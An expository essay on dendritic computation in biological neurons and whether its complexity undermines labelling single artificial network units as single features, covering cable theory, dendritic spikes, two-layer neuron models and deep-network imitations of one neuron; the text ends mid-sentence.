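# Dendritic Computation and the Reading of Single Artificial Units as Single Features

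## The question and the terms it depends on

Dendritic computation is the processing a neuron does in its dendrites, the branches that receive its inputs, before those inputs affect the soma (the cell body) and determine whether the cell fires. Measurements of single cells have overturned the earlier view, recounted by Hu, Glatz and Palmer (2026) in *Local processors*, that dendrites are passive cables that do little more than add up incoming signals. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell type of the cortex. They needed a network five to eight layers deep to match the timing of the cell's output to the millisecond. Those networks usually had about 1,000 artificial units for one biological cell, according to Quanta Magazine's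 *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron* (2021).

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained model's behaviour using the numbers inside it. One of its oldest methods is to pick a single unit of the network, collect the inputs that activate it most strongly, and write down what they have in common, such as snow or Python code. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, describes one feature per unit as the ideal case and units that break this pattern as a major obstacle. Researchers still use the method. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) audits a language model's ethical reasoning with the help of written descriptions of single units and clusters of units, supplied by the research group Transluce.

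If it takes a thousand artificial units to imitate one biological neuron, it seems naive to sum up a unit, which machine learning named after the neuron, in a single word. Whether this warning is sound depends on terms that neuroscience and machine learning use loosely, and on a distinction that the word "complex" tends to obscure.

### The terms

A neuron is a nerve cell. Machine-learning papers use the same word for one element of an artificial network, which is half the trouble, so that element needs a name of its own: a unit. In its plainest form a unit computes

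y = φ(w·x + b)

where x is the list of inputs, w a list of weights, b a constant, and φ a fixed nonlinear function. Computational neuroscientists call a model of this kind a point neuron, because it shrinks the cell to a point without internal parts. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, a set of course notes, work through a small case. The inputs are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, b is zero, and φ is the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, and since that is positive, 0.666 is also the output. Nothing else goes on inside the unit.

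A feature is a property of the input that a network represents and uses. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, require that a feature both predict the presence of a concept and causally affect what the model does with it. Their example is a unit for "blue" whose output is large whenever the current word is "blue" and near zero otherwise. When researchers change that output by hand, the model's text shifts towards or away from blue things. A unit that passes this test for one concept is monosemantic. Feucht and Bau describe a likely case in a network that classifies photographs of scenes, where one unit responds to snow and removing it lowers the network's accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10 percent.

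A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated features. A common example is a unit in an image model that responds to both cats and cars. *What are polysemantic neurons*, an introductory article, explains how to check whether such a unit instead detects something the two share, such as sleekness. A sleekness detector should also respond to snakes and ferrets, but when researchers generated many images to excite such a unit, they got only cats and cars.

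The check covers only the shared properties that someone thinks to try. Barez and colleagues allow that a concept may have no natural description in human language, so a unit could look polysemantic because the observer lacks a word for what it represents. A researcher can also make the opposite error and describe a unit too broadly. Feucht and Bau report the concern that a small model may have one unit for text in capitals where a large model has separate units for acronyms, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. A researcher who tests only for "capitals" would misdescribe all three of the large model's units.

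Neuroscientists have a related term, mixed selectivity, for neurons that respond to combinations of task variables. The Kempner Institute's *Mechanistic Interpretability* gives the example of dopamine neurons, which encode both the value and the salience of a stimulus. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) describe mixed selectivity and polysemanticity as similar notions, but note that theorists of the brain credit mixed responses with making a population of neurons flexible and expressive, while interpretability researchers mostly want to get rid of them. The terms are not quite synonyms, since value and salience are two aspects of one event, unlike the cats and cars that a polysemantic unit might respond to.

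### What an element computes and what its output stands for

Saying that an element computes a complicated function describes how its inputs produce its output, while saying that its output stands for several things describes what the rest of the system, or an observer, can conclude from that output. People easily confuse the two claims, and the warning is persuasive in large part because of that confusion.

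In an informal note, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah compares a unit, or a direction across many units, to a variable in a computer program. A variable named "raining" might get its value from one moisture sensor or from a weather model of a million lines. The name fits equally well in both cases, because what a variable stands for doesn't depend on how hard its value was to compute.

The reverse case takes one line of arithmetic. Give a unit two inputs, one equal to 1 when there is a cat in the picture and one equal to 1 when there is a car. Set both weights to 1 and b to zero:

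y = max(0, x_cat + x_car)

The output y is 1 for a cat alone and 1 for a car alone, so the two cases can't be distinguished from y. The unit is polysemantic even though its arithmetic is very simple, so complexity is not the cause.

Brains have the opposite combination, a complex cell with a simple output. *Passive Dendrites Enable Single Neurons to Compute Linearly Non-separable Functions* discusses an observation by Jia and colleagues on neurons in the upper layers of the cortex. Such a neuron can respond most strongly to stripes moving in one direction, even though its individual branches respond best to other orientations or to none in particular. Anyone who recorded only the neuron's output would label it with that direction, and the label would be correct for striped patterns.

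A neuron can be both internally complex and ambiguous in its output. *Parallel Computational Subunits in Dentate Granule Cells Generate Multiple Place Fields* argues that in one type of hippocampal cell, branches that work independently of each other can give a single neuron several place fields, or locations at which it fires. There the internal complexity does produce an ambiguous output, but this has to be shown for the cell in question because it does not follow from complexity alone.

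### Where the single-unit habit comes from

In the late nineteenth century Camillo Golgi held that nervous tissue forms one continuous net, while Santiago Ramón y Cajal, using Golgi's own staining method, argued that it consists of separate cells. Wilhelm Waldeyer coined the word "neuron" for such a cell (*Wilhelm Waldeyer*). Cajal's view prevailed and became the neuron doctrine, which holds that the individual neuron is the structural and functional unit of the nervous system. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts reduced the neuron to a device that sums weighted inputs and applies a threshold. According to Fitch (2023), in *Cellular computation and cognition*, they were interested in what a network of such devices could compute. Fitch suspects that Cajal would see today's artificial networks as a step back towards Golgi. Machine learning researchers kept both the device and the word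 "neuron". Meanwhile, the neuron doctrine grew into a theory of perception. Barlow (1972), in *Single Units and Sensation*, proposed five "dogmas", the first of which is that researchers should study interactions between cells and nothing on a larger or smaller scale. In a passage quoted in *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World*, Barlow also held that perceptions arise from "a rather small number of neurons" in a mostly silent population, with single cells responding selectively to their own "trigger features". Interpretability researchers adopted both this approach and its vocabulary. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes early unit-by-unit studies as homage to the neuron doctrine, and *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* (2025) traces them to reports of neurons that respond to one person. *Identifying Interpretable Visual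 Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) calls feature visualization, the search for an image that excites a unit as much as possible, the "single-unit electrophysiology" of artificial networks.

### Three versions of the warning

No one seems to have published a full argument from dendrites to the labelling of units. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Neuron That Wanted to Be God* comes close when it calls the oversimple model of the neuron the "original sin" of AI, but it criticizes the foundations on which companies build and doesn't discuss how units are read. *Model Reduction as Interpretability*, by a neuroscientist turning to AI safety, connects the complexity of single neurons with the interpretation of AI models, but it draws the opposite lesson, that under a well-chosen condition a few readable quantities can predict the output of a very complicated cell. The three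 versions of the argument below are therefore reconstructions.

The argument from likeness is the one most people will think of.

- L1. Machine learning modelled its units on neurons.
- L2. A neuron computes a complicated function of its inputs.
- L3. What machine learning modelled on neurons shares their complexity.
- L4. If an element computes a complicated function, its output stands for several things.
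- Therefore a unit's output stands for several things.

L1 is documented. L2 rests on experiments with dendritic spikes (brief electrical events confined to part of the tree) and on attempts to imitate a whole cell with an artificial network. The extent of L2 is unsettled. In a June 2026 abstract that the blog New Savanna (2026) reposted, Ido Aizenbud and colleagues say that what a neuron can compute is still an open question because there is no systematic way to measure it.

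L3 is doubtful from the start because McCulloch and Pitts arrived at their unit by leaving out the neuron's complexity. He and colleagues list this difference among the points where comparison between brains and AI misleads, since a neuron has distinct functional parts and a unit has a weighted sum and a nonlinearity. A weak form of L3 could still hold because many language models now use gated units, which multiply two weighted sums together.

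If the cell that signals one direction of movement is a fair example, L4 is false as a general rule. It might still hold for most neurons, and only studies of what a neuron's output conveys to other cells can settle that. Engineers have also built artificial networks whose units have dendrites. These units have the complexity wrongly assumed in L3, so researchers can use them to test L4 outside the brain.

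The argument from method makes no claim that units resemble neurons. It concerns the people who study them.

- M1. Neuroscientists treated the neuron as a simple element because this made the brain easier to study.
- M2. They were wrong.
- M3. Interpretability researchers treat the unit as a simple element for the same reason.
- Therefore their step deserves suspicion.

M1 is a little unfair. Fitch, a strong critic of the point neuron, grants that practising neuroscientists never stopped studying cells, and dates the evidence for richer operations inside them to the 1980s at the latest. The point-neuron simplification survived mainly among people who modelled networks. For M2, the model's purpose matters, because a model can be wrong about a cell's machinery and still predict its output well enough. Research on simplified descriptions of neurons shows when that happens.

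M3 is the weak point because "simple" changes its meaning there. The point neuron model simplified how a cell computes. A researcher who labels an artificial unit "snow" is instead making a claim about what the unit's output represents. The label doesn't simplify the unit's computation, for which the exact formula is available.

A closer precedent in neuroscience is the early focus on single cells and simple stimuli. He et al. recall that researchers worked this way because their instruments could measure little else, and that they turned to whole populations once they could record many neurons together. Interpretability researchers face the same temptation to focus on single units, because the output of one unit is the easiest thing to read off a network. This is a reason to check the labels given to units, though it doesn't show that they are wrong. Researchers can check them unusually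 directly in an artificial network, because they can record and alter its internal numbers. Tests of how well single units can be read in current models are therefore more relevant to M3 than any analogy.

The argument from the choice of unit asks for the least.

- U1. Anatomy fixes the boundary of a neuron, and a designer fixes the boundary of a unit.
- U2. Which features a system represents depends on what it has learned.
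- U3. Nothing guarantees that the boundaries of features fall where the boundaries of neurons or units do.
- Therefore the match between one unit and one feature needs evidence in each case.

Dendrites serve here only to illustrate that the obvious element may be the wrong one. If they turned out to be passive cables, L2 and M2 would be false, but this argument would be unaffected. Even neuroscientists disagree about where the right boundary lies. *Biological detail and graph structure in network neuroscience* says that choosing a meaningful unit is non-trivial even within one neuron, and Hu and colleagues report candidates ranging from whole regions of the dendritic tree to single spines, the tiny protrusions that receive synapses. A neuron that computes more also does not necessarily contain smaller units. *Passive Dendrites Enable Single Neurons to Compute Linearly Non-separable Functions*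 shows that a neuron can gain computing power from its branches acting jointly, with no branch computing a separate part of the answer.

For artificial networks, U3 has some mathematical support. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that the weights and activations of a purely linear network can be rewritten in any set of coordinates, so there is no reason for a feature to line up with a single unit. The nonlinear function φ acts on each unit separately, which gives features some reason to line up with single units. Barez and colleagues therefore treat the units inside such a layer as a "privileged" set of coordinates. This does not guarantee alignment, and they also describe networks whose features spread across many units. How often that happens, and whether superposition (the storage of more features than a network has dimensions) is the cause, are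 empirical questions, and the answers determine how much U3 should worry anyone who labels a unit today.

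## How a dendritic tree computes

The argument from likeness assumes that a neuron computes a complicated function of its inputs. Whether it does depends on what happens to signals between the synapses, where they enter the dendritic tree, and the soma. If enough voltage builds up at the soma, the cell fires an action potential, a pulse of about a millisecond that travels down its axon to other cells. The point neuron model replaces everything before the action potential with a weighted sum.

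### Passive spread

An excitatory synapse lets positive charge into a branch and so raises the voltage there, which physiologists call depolarizing it. Some of the charge flows towards the soma and some leaks out through the membrane on the way. Wilfrid Rall, whose work Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025) recount in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, treated dendrites as leaky electrical cables. In a long, uniform cable a steady change in voltage shrinks exponentially with distance:

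V(x) = V(0) · e^(−x/λ)

Here V(0) is the voltage change at the synapse, V(x) is the change at distance x, and λ is the length constant, the distance over which the change falls to about 37 percent of its starting value. In *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020) attached one electrode to the dendrite and another to the soma of human cells and found a λ of 195 micrometres. The somas lay about 850 micrometres below the brain's surface, and the main dendrites ran most of the way up. With that λ, an input 400 micrometres from the soma arrives with 13 percent of its original voltage, and one at 800 micrometres with less than 2 percent.

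A brief signal changes shape as well as size. In Rall's solution, the voltage after a pulse of current is a sum of exponential decays:

V(t) = c₀e^(−t/τ₀) + c₁e^(−t/τ₁) + c₂e^(−t/τ₂) + …

The slowest term, with time constant τ₀, reflects leakage through the membrane, and the faster ones reflect charge evening out between the stimulated spot and the rest of the tree. The time constants are the same throughout a given tree, but the coefficients c₀, c₁, c₂ depend on position, so identical synapses at different distances from the soma produce different voltage curves there.

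Passive inputs don't add up exactly either. The current through an open synapse is

I = g(E − V)

where g is the synapse's conductance, V is the voltage of the branch, and E is the voltage at which the current stops, roughly 0 millivolts for an excitatory synapse. In a branch resting at −70 millivolts, the difference that drives the current is 70 millivolts. If neighbouring synapses have already raised the branch to −35, the same synapse passes only half as much current. Inputs that crowd onto one branch therefore saturate it, and their joint effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

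### Dendritic spikes

Dendritic membranes contain channels that open as the voltage rises and let in more charge, and this feedback can turn a modest input into a dendritic spike. Without these channels, dendrites would be only cables, and the most distant synapses would hardly matter. Hu and colleagues describe three kinds of dendritic spike, each named after the channel that carries it.

| Spike | Trigger | Reach | Duration |
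|---|---|---|---|
| NMDA | Glutamate at synapses on a branch that is already depolarized | About 30 micrometres along one branch | 50 to 100 milliseconds |
| Calcium | Strong depolarization of the apical dendrite, for example by several NMDA spikes | Can spread widely and reach the soma | Tens to hundreds of milliseconds |
| Sodium | Local voltage above threshold, almost anywhere in the tree | Local, and may not reach the soma | A few milliseconds |

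The NMDA receptor is a channel with two locks. It needs the transmitter glutamate, which arrives from another cell, and it needs a voltage high enough to drive out a magnesium ion that plugs its pore. Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, model the second condition with a formula for the fraction of the receptor's conductance that is free of the plug:

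G(V) = 1 / (1 + [Mg²⁺] · e^(−0.077V) / 3.57)

At a magnesium concentration [Mg²⁺] of 1 millimolar, G is about 0.01 when V is −75 millivolts, 0.14 at −40 and 0.43 at −20. A single active synapse on a resting branch therefore gets almost no current through its NMDA receptors. When several neighbouring synapses are active together, they raise the voltage enough to unblock some receptors, whose current raises it further and unblocks more. Hu and colleagues liken this to a logical AND because the branch responds strongly only when inputs coincide.

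Calcium spikes have the greatest effect on the cell's output. A calcium spike that reaches the soma can produce a burst of action potentials instead of ordinary firing. Sodium spikes can amplify a local signal without affecting the soma, so some activity in a branch does not affect the cell's output.

When a cell fires, the action potential travels down the axon and also back up into the dendrites as a back-propagating action potential. This signal weakens as it travels, and Gidon and colleagues measured a length constant of 290 micrometres for it in their human cells. When they made the soma fire ten times at 50 pulses per second, no calcium entered the far apical branches. Ten pulses at 200 per second reached most of the apical dendrite, but had much less effect at the tips.

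Back-propagation allows inputs at opposite ends of a pyramidal cell to interact. The basal dendrites, which surround the soma, receive mainly sensory input on its way up through the cortex. The apical dendrite, which rises towards the surface, receives mainly feedback about context from other areas. When basal input makes the cell fire, the action potential travels back up the apical dendrite. If feedback reaches the distal branches at that moment, the two together can set off a calcium spike there, which spreads down to the soma and makes the cell fire a burst. Hu and colleagues suggest that this lets a single neuron associate a sensory signal with its context. A single weighted sum cannot represent this loop, in which the cell's output changes how it treats its next input.

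### Two layers in one cell

A neuron whose branches each have a threshold resembles a small network. Bartlett Mel and colleagues, according to Quanta Magazine's *Hidden Computational Power Found in the Arms of Neurons*, had found that dendrites have thresholds and input-output curves distinct from those of the whole cell. Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003), in *Pyramidal neuron as two-layer neural network*, condensed this into a simple model, which can take the form

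y = g( Σ_j α_j s( Σ_i w_ij x_i ) )

The activity of input i is x_i, and w_ij is the strength of its synapse on branch j, or zero if it has none there. The inner sum is the total input to branch j. The function s is a sigmoid, which stays low for weak input, rises steeply and then levels off. The weight of branch j's output at the soma is α_j. The outer sum adds the weighted branch outputs, and g is a threshold function that converts the total into the firing rate y. If s were a straight line, the two sums would reduce to one and the formula would describe a point neuron.

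Poirazi and colleagues tested the formula against a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell from CA1, a region of the hippocampus. They activated dozens of synapses at high frequency in the apical dendrites and compared the simulated firing rate with the formula's prediction. The formula, which has one sigmoid for each of several dozen thin end branches, predicted the rate well enough for them to propose it as a useful abstraction of the whole cell, provided that average firing rates carry the neural code. Because they compared one computer model with another, the test showed how far a detailed simulation can be simplified, but not how closely a living cell follows the formula.

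*Challenging the point neuron dogma* applies the scheme beyond pyramidal cells, to simulated basket cells, which are a type of inhibitory neuron. In these cells, one group of branches amplifies its input and another dampens it.

### A function no point neuron can compute

A cell with four inputs shows what the extra layer adds. Inputs a and b arrive on one branch, c and d on another. Each input is 1 when active and 0 otherwise, and every synapse has strength 1. A branch produces 1 if both of its inputs are active and 0 otherwise, and the cell fires if at least one branch produces 1.

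When a and b are active, the first branch receives 2 and produces 1, and the cell fires. The same happens on the second branch with c and d. When a and c are active, or b and d, each branch receives only 1 and produces 0, so the cell stays silent. All four cases involve two active synapses of equal strength, so they differ only in where the synapses sit.

A point neuron would need weights w_a, w_b, w_c, w_d and a threshold θ that satisfy four conditions:

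w_a + w_b ≥ θ (fires for ab)

w_c + w_d ≥ θ (fires for cd)

w_a + w_c < θ (silent for ac)

w_b + w_d < θ (silent for bd)

Adding the first two inequalities gives w_a + w_b + w_c + w_d ≥ 2θ, but adding the last two gives w_a + w_b + w_c + w_d < 2θ. The sum can't be both, so no weights work, even negative ones. Mathematicians call such a function linearly non-separable.

As with the unit for cats and cars, we can't tell from the arithmetic alone whether one label would fit the cell, because ab and cd could represent either two views of the same face or a face and a smell.

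Saturating branches can also compute this kind of function, without dendritic spikes. For example, a cell could have a and c on one branch and b and d on the other, with each branch producing at most 1 however many of its inputs are active, and a firing threshold of 2. The cell fires for ab and cd because both branches produce 1. It stays silent for ac and bd because both inputs are on the same branch, which saturates at 1 while the other produces 0. Unlike the spiking version, this cell also fires for ad and bc. Four saturating branches that receive the pairs ac, ad, bc and bd, with a cell threshold of 4, would exclude those two cases.

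*Passive Dendrites Enable Single Neurons to Compute Linearly Non-separable Functions* proves that a neuron with enough saturating branches can compute every on/off function that is possible with purely excitatory input. With six inputs, adding one spiking branch to a point neuron let it compute more than 9,000 new functions, while adding one saturating branch gave it fewer, though still thousands. A realistic model of the cerebellar stellate cell, a small inhibitory neuron with passive dendrites, could also compute a linearly non-separable function. The ability to compute functions that a point neuron cannot is therefore probably common among neurons, and evidence of it in a particular cell does not show that the cell has dendritic spikes.

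### A response that falls as input grows

Exclusive-or (XOR) outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is active and 0 when both or neither are. A neuron that computes it must therefore stop firing when the second input becomes active alongside the first. This can't happen if all its synapses are excitatory and its branches' responses never decline as input increases. Single-layer artificial networks can't compute XOR either, which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969, according to Quanta Magazine.

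Gidon and colleagues found a dendritic response with the right shape in slices of human cortex that surgeons had removed from patients with epilepsy or tumours. Injecting current into the distal apical dendrite often produced repeated spikes that began in the dendrite. Blocking sodium channels left these spikes intact in four cells, while blocking calcium channels with cadmium abolished them in five. The spikes lasted 4.4 milliseconds on average, which is unusually short for calcium events. They also appeared in four cells from tumour patients, so epilepsy is unlikely to explain them.

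The odd property was their size. An ordinary action potential is equally large however strong the stimulus, as long as it crosses the threshold. These dendritic spikes were largest at the threshold and shrank as the current grew. Averaged over 12 dendrites, their amplitude followed

A(I) = A_max · e^(−(I − 1)/0.39)

where I is the injected current as a multiple of the threshold current, and A_max is the amplitude at threshold. At twice the threshold, the formula leaves about 8 percent of the full amplitude. If two inputs each supply just the threshold current, either one alone produces a full spike, and both together produce almost none.

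The experimenters demonstrated XOR itself only in a computer model. They gave a simulated cell two groups of 25 synapses, X and Y, on the same part of the apical dendrite. Activating either group alone set off a large dendritic spike, and activating both together produced a smaller one. Adding 20 inhibitory synapses at the same spot restored the large spike, because the inhibition brought the total input back towards the level that produces the largest spike.

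The effect on a real cell's output is less clear. Dendritic spikes triggered action potentials at the soma in 17 of 37 cells and stayed in the dendrite in the other 20. Among 12 cells in which repeated dendritic spikes reached the soma, four fired less as the dendritic current grew. In one of these four, currents of 260 and 275 picoamperes made the soma fire, while weaker and stronger currents did not.

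Panayiota Poirazi, who worked on both the two-layer model and the human study, told Quanta Magazine that two dendrites together could already compute XOR. For example, each input could excite a different branch and inhibit the other. She asked why the brain would then build more complicated parts inside the cell. Nobody yet knows what human neurons use the declining response for, if anything.

The response does show that the proof about ab and cd rules out only point neurons whose output never falls as the sum grows. If a, b, c and d have weights 1, 4, 2 and 3, and φ is large at 5 and zero at other whole numbers, then ab and cd both add up to 5, while ac gives 3 and bd gives 7. This point neuron therefore separates ab and cd from ac and bd without any branches. The shape of the nonlinearity can perform some of the computation that the two-layer model attributes to structure.

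Other human cells may behave differently. In *Are Human Dendrites Different?*, Fişek and Häusser (2020) describe this work and a study by Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues as the first recordings of their kind from dendrites of human cortical neurons, and stress that species may differ. Gidon and colleagues note that dendrites of layer 5 pyramidal cells, which most single-cell modelling is based on, seem to be less excitable in humans than in rodents.

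Li and colleagues tested whether neurons could still compute XOR with more natural input. In models of three human neurons, they activated each synapse at its own random times. Activating one group of synapses made the cell fire. Activating two groups together held the dendrite at a high, steady voltage from which it could not produce further spikes, a state called depolarization block. The block spread to the soma and silenced the cell. In the configurations they repeated 20 times with different random inputs, the XOR pattern appeared in 18 to 20 runs. It failed completely when all the synapses in a group were active at the same instant, because the voltage fell too soon for the block to develop. Experimenters have not yet looked for this effect in living cells.

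### Sensitivity to order

The two-layer formula contains no variable for time. A real branch can respond differently to the same synapses depending on the order in which they are activated, and Rall's simulations showed that even a passive cable can do this. Suppose that signals from three synapses take 2, 4 and 6 milliseconds to reach the soma. If the farthest synapse is active first and the others follow at intervals of 2 milliseconds, all three signals arrive at 6 milliseconds. In the opposite order they arrive at 2, 6 and 10 milliseconds, and the peak voltage at the soma is lower.

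Branco, Clark and Häusser (2010) tested the effect of input order in living neurons by stimulating chosen points along a single dendrite of a cortical pyramidal cell. They used two-photon uncaging, in which a focused laser releases glutamate from an inactive compound. Stimulating the same points in a different order changed the voltage at the soma. Tamura, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023) report in *Discrimination and learning of temporal input sequences in a cerebellar Purkinje cell* that the sequences lasted hundreds of milliseconds, compared with tens at most in Rall's passive cable.

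A dendritic branch responds more strongly to a sequence of inputs that starts at its tip than to one that starts near the soma, because of its NMDA receptors and its shape. The branch tapers towards its tip, where a given current produces a larger change in voltage. Inputs at the tip therefore free NMDA receptors from their magnesium block early in the sequence, and the branch amplifies the inputs that follow.

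This ability is narrower than it may sound. *History-Dependent Excitability as a Single-Cell Substrate of Transient Memory for Information Discrimination* points out that the selectivity Branco and colleagues found amounts to a consistent preference for sequences running towards the soma. *Dendritic heterosynaptic plasticity arises from calcium-based input learning* adds that a passive cable without learning always has this preference, so to recognize arbitrary sequences, a neuron must be able to learn those running outward too.

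Tamura and colleagues simulated a Purkinje cell, the large output neuron of the cerebellar cortex, and found that the order of inputs made no difference to whether it fired under most of the conditions tested. For one stretch of thin dendrite, they tried 7,600 combinations of pulse number, strength and interval, each in both directions. The cell fired only for the inward order in 199 combinations, only for the outward order in 322, for both in 2,328 and for neither in 4,751. Averaged over many starting points, it distinguished direction in about 3 percent of cases on the thinner dendrites and 1 percent on the main one. The outward preferences show that active channels can overcome a passive cable's bias toward the inward order. In this cell, a calcium channel contributed to the effect instead of NMDA receptors. Simulated learning could also reverse a preference.

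Slower chemical mechanisms might let a dendrite recognize input sequences over the longer times that matter for behaviour. Bhalla (2017), in *Synaptic input sequence discrimination on behavioral timescales mediated by reaction-diffusion chemistry*, modelled chemical waves that travel along a dendrite and grow when each new input arrives at a point just as the wave gets there.

Xiao, Yadav and Jayant (2024), in *Probing multiplexed basal dendritic computations using two-photon 3D holographic uncaging*, stimulated several basal branches of a neuron at once. Dendritic nonlinearities helped the cell respond to different input patterns with different spike timing as well as different firing rates, and dendritic sodium spikes were critical for telling the patterns apart. A formula that predicts only average firing rates would miss the differences in timing.

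### Where the two-layer picture breaks down

The formula also assumes that branches work independently until the soma adds up their outputs. Eberhardt, Herz and Häusler (2019), in *Tuft dendrites of pyramidal neurons operate as feedback-modulated functional subunits*, tested this in a detailed model of a CA1 cell. They stimulated two branches with strengths s₁ and s₂ and recorded the response r, the average rise in voltage at the soma over the next 50 milliseconds. If the two-layer model holds, then

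r = f₃(f₁(s₁) + f₂(s₂))

where f₁ and f₂ describe the branches and f₃ describes the final step at the soma.

To avoid having to know f₃, they varied s₁ and s₂ together so that r stayed constant, which means that f₁(s₁) + f₂(s₂) must also stay constant. Two such curves are enough to work out f₁ and f₂. They used a third curve as a test, measuring the error as the variance of the predicted responses along it relative to the variance across the first two.

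For apical branches near the soma, the error was below 4 percent in every pair. All but six of these branches didn't need two layers, because they could be combined into one unit that just added its inputs. But in the tuft, the fine branches at the far end of the apical dendrite, most pairs gave errors above 25 percent.

Eberhardt and colleagues repaired the model by adding feedback:

r = f₃(f₁(s₁ + g₁(r)) + f₂(s₂ + g₂(r)))

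The terms g₁(r) and g₂(r) add to each branch's input an amount that depends on the cell's overall response. Activity elsewhere in the cell spreads back into the branch and usually brings it closer to its threshold. With these terms included, the error fell below 4 percent for more than 72 percent of the tuft pairs. So the tuft's branches still act as subunits, but each branch's threshold depends on activity in the others.

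The two-layer model fitted the same simulated cell without any feedback when the researchers looked at firing rates instead of responses to brief, precisely timed inputs. This agrees with the condition Poirazi and colleagues had set. How complicated the neuron is therefore depends on which aspect of its output is to be explained.

Researchers disagree about the number of subunits for a similar reason. Poirazi and colleagues counted one for each thin end branch. An NMDA spike that spreads 30 micrometres may occupy only part of a branch, which would suggest more subunits, while the lumped branches near the soma suggest fewer. Shapira and colleagues counted simultaneous, independent NMDA spikes and found about 25 in model human cells from layers 2 and 3 and 14 in the corresponding rat cells. Hu and colleagues provisionally treat each branch as a subunit. They attribute part of the disagreement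 to researchers asking different questions, and warn that very small compartments may add detail that does not affect how a network behaves. Researchers who fit a deep artificial network to a whole cell do not have to choose a subunit, because they need only the cell's inputs and output.

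## How deep an artificial network must be to imitate one neuron

The best-known estimate, from *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), is that an artificial network needs five to eight layers to reproduce the output of a layer 5 pyramidal cell. This estimate comes from a computer experiment and depends on several choices the researchers made.

### The 2021 experiment

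In the preprint of *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) started from a detailed simulation of a rat neuron that Etay Hay and others had published in 2011. The simulation divides the dendritic tree into small compartments and solves equations for the voltage in each. The researchers gave each dendritic segment one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse, which they activated at random, at an average rate that varied over time. The runs totaled more than 200 hours of simulated time. For every millisecond, the researchers recorded the voltage at the soma and whether the cell fired.

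They then trained temporally convolutional networks to predict both from the synaptic input alone. A unit in the first layer of such a network computes

h(t) = φ( Σ_i Σ_d w_i,d x_i(t − d) + b )

where x_i(t − d) is 1 if synapse i was active d milliseconds before time t, and 0 otherwise. The inner sum runs over a fixed window of recent milliseconds, and the weights w_i,d are the same at every moment t. Apart from the window, this is an ordinary artificial unit. Units in later layers do the same with the outputs of the layer below, so each added layer can extend the stretch of the past that affects the prediction. Three layers with windows of 50, 10 and 10 milliseconds, for example, cover 50 + 9 + 9 = 68 milliseconds.

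Beniaguev and colleagues scored the predicted spikes by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the network assigns a higher chance of a spike to a random millisecond in which the cell fired than to a random millisecond in which it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. They counted a fit as good if its AUC was at least 0.9910.

The researchers searched thoroughly among fully connected networks, which have no sliding windows in their later layers, and found none that fitted the cell well. The first successful network was convolutional, with seven layers, 128 units per layer and a history of 153 milliseconds. Its AUC was 0.9911, and it explained 94.6 percent of the variance in the somatic voltage. It had 896 units in total, close to the popular figure of about 1,000 units for one neuron. The researchers then trained 75 networks of various sizes on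 this cell and found that a good fit took five to eight layers.

To check the method, they applied it to an integrate-and-fire neuron, a point neuron whose voltage leaks away between inputs and resets after each spike. A network with a single hidden unit and 80 milliseconds of input history imitated it with an AUC of 0.9973, so the method can detect when a cell is simple.

The seven-layer network also predicted the cell's response to input unlike anything in its training, such as synchronous activity confined to one part of the tree. Deeper networks were more accurate on such input than shallower ones, which suggests that the extra layers captured something about the cell itself and not only the statistics of the random input.

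A network with an AUC of 0.991 can still produce more false alarms than there are real spikes, because spikes are rare. A cell that fires once a second spikes in about 1,000 of every million milliseconds. If the network raises a false alarm in 0.2 percent of the silent milliseconds, it produces about 2,000 false alarms, twice the number of real spikes. Some of these may fall within a millisecond or two of a real spike, but the AUC doesn't measure how many.

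### What the NMDA receptors contribute

Beniaguev and colleagues repeated the experiment without the NMDA receptors, leaving the excitatory synapses with only AMPA receptors, which open regardless of voltage. To compensate for the lost current, they raised the input rate until the cell fired as often as before.

A fully connected network with one hidden layer of 128 units and 43 milliseconds of history now reached an AUC of 0.9913. The cell still had its full dendritic tree, calcium channels and occasional calcium spikes, so these were not enough to make it hard to imitate. A single hidden unit, which had been enough for the integrate-and-fire cell, failed here, so the cell still did not behave like a point neuron.

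The weights of the fitted networks suggest one reason for the difference. Without NMDA receptors, the weights on inputs to the apical tuft were close to zero, so those inputs were of almost no use in predicting when the cell would fire. With the receptors, some first-layer units depended heavily on the tuft. NMDA receptors therefore complicate the cell partly by letting distant synapses influence the soma, which they otherwise could not do.

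The depth required depends on how widely the synapses are spread across the dendritic tree, as well as on the receptors. When the researchers restricted the synapses to smaller parts of the tree, the cell became easier to imitate. One hidden layer of four units was enough to imitate a single branch with nine NMDA synapses from a layer 2/3 cell, which Branco and colleagues had modelled in their work on input order. One of the four units responded most to activity that moved from the tip of the branch towards the soma. The network's predictions of the peak somatic voltage for different input orders correlated with the simulation at 0.99, compared with 0.86 for the index of direction that Branco and colleagues had proposed.

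### Human and rat neurons

Instead of looking for the smallest network that fits a cell, one can fix the network and measure how badly it fits different cells. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, did this for 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal neurons, three from each of four divisions of the cortex. The study appeared in PNAS in 2026 under a different title. The imitating network always had three layers of 128 units, and the researchers adjusted the input so that every cell fired about once a second. They converted the AUC into a functional complexity index:

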